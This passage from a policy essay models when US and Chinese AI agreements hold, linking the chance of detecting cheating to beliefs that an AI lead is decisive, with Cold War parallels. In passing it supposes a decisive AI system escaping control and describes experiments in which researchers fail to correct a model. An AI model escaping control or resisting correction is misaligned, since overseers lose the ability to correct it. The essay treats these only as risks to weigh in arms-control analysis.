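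12(1 − d) + 100d = 12 + 88d,

and the government will comply if the chance of detection is at least

(2 + 88d) / (7 + 88d).

| Chance of detecting cheating | Highest d at which the government complies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 49% |
| 95% | Any |

With 80 percent detection, an agreement holds only if each government thinks there is at most about a 20 percent chance that a lead would be decisive. With 90 percent detection, it can hold even if they think the chance is close to 50 percent. Better inspection can therefore replace much of the effort to persuade governments that a lead would not be decisive.

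Evidence makes the most difference to governments that already doubt that AI will be decisive. If d, the probability they assign to this, falls from 90 to 60 percent, the required chance of detection falls only from 94 to 92 percent, whereas a fall in d from 40 to 10 percent lowers it from 88 to 68 percent. An official who is nearly certain that AI will be decisive could become much less certain and still need almost perfect inspection.

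Evidence would have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments. If American officials learned from a secret trial that AI could not find submarines, they would have less reason to cheat and less to fear from Chinese cheating. But China would still be tempted to cheat if it believed that AI could find them. Evidence that both governments can see is therefore more useful than stronger evidence that only one has.

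### When danger looks like power

Evidence that AI is dangerous may also be evidence that it is powerful. Nuclear tests were evidence of both danger and power. In 1961 Sakharov, who was worried about genetic damage from fallout, urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to continue a pause in testing. Khrushchev answered that tests would show the Americans they could not intimidate the Soviet Union, and his government then exploded the largest bomb in history.

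The attack on Hugging Face drew a similar response. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down. *Red Kraken*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the attack one of two "harbingers of a new age of cyber strategy". The other is a speech in which Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global order for AI. The essay concludes that the United States needs to understand how to strengthen its cyber defenses.

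Suppose that before an incident, a government puts d, the chance that a lead is decisive, at 20 percent and sees no risk of losing control. A detection chance of about 80 percent is then enough to sustain an agreement. The incident persuades the government that d is 50 percent and that a decisive system has a 20 percent chance of escaping control. If losing control is worth −100, as before, the expected prize rises from about 30 to 36, and the required chance of detection rises to 84 percent. The agreement is now harder to sustain, even though the government is more afraid. With these numbers, the chance of a decisive system escaping control would have to exceed 26 percent before the incident made an agreement easier.

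Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses a mathematical model of the race to reach a related conclusion, that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Experiments would have to establish how large those risks are. The most useful ones would show a failure of control without revealing a new ability. For example, if researchers repeatedly tried and failed to correct a model that both governments already had, the governments would learn that they could not rely on it as a weapon, without learning of a new one.

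### Who collects the evidence

The people who know most about a weapon often benefit from the belief that it matters. Soviet weapons designers used the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to win support for projects they had begun years earlier. They included the Mir space station in the package of anti-SDI programs, probably to get more reliable funding. In November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of an anti-satellite missile, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon. It was usually enough for designers to say that the Americans were building such a weapon, and they did not need to prove that it would be useful.

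American officials looked at Soviet programs in the same way. In February 1987 Reagan's advisers met to discuss SDI. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, Robert Gates, the acting head of the CIA, opened the discussion by saying that the Soviet Union was continuing work on its own missile defenses. He was right, but that same month Soviet officials cancelled a laser satellite's planned weapon-related experiments, which they thought might interfere with arms control.

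AI companies collect most of the evidence on what their models can do, and they earn money when governments believe the models are powerful. Even METR's staff could publish only what Anthropic allowed. An intelligence agency that finds a model useful has a reason to call it irreplaceable, and organizations that campaign against superintelligence depend on donors who think it dangerous. These incentives don't show that any of them is wrong, but a government should not let any one of them both run the tests and judge the results.

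Bringing in outsiders does not guarantee a better judgement. In 1976 the CIA's director appointed a group of conservatives, known as Team B, to challenge the agency's estimate that the two superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear strength. The group was independent of the CIA's analysts, but its members were chosen partly for their views. They argued that the Soviet Union was seeking and achieving superiority, although Soviet war planners had by then privately concluded that nobody could win a nuclear war in Europe.

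A government could ask people who disagree to choose a test together and write down in advance which results would change their minds. American and Chinese researchers could do the same with models whose weights are already public. Neither country would have to let the other into its secret laboratories, and each could repeat the other's experiments at home.
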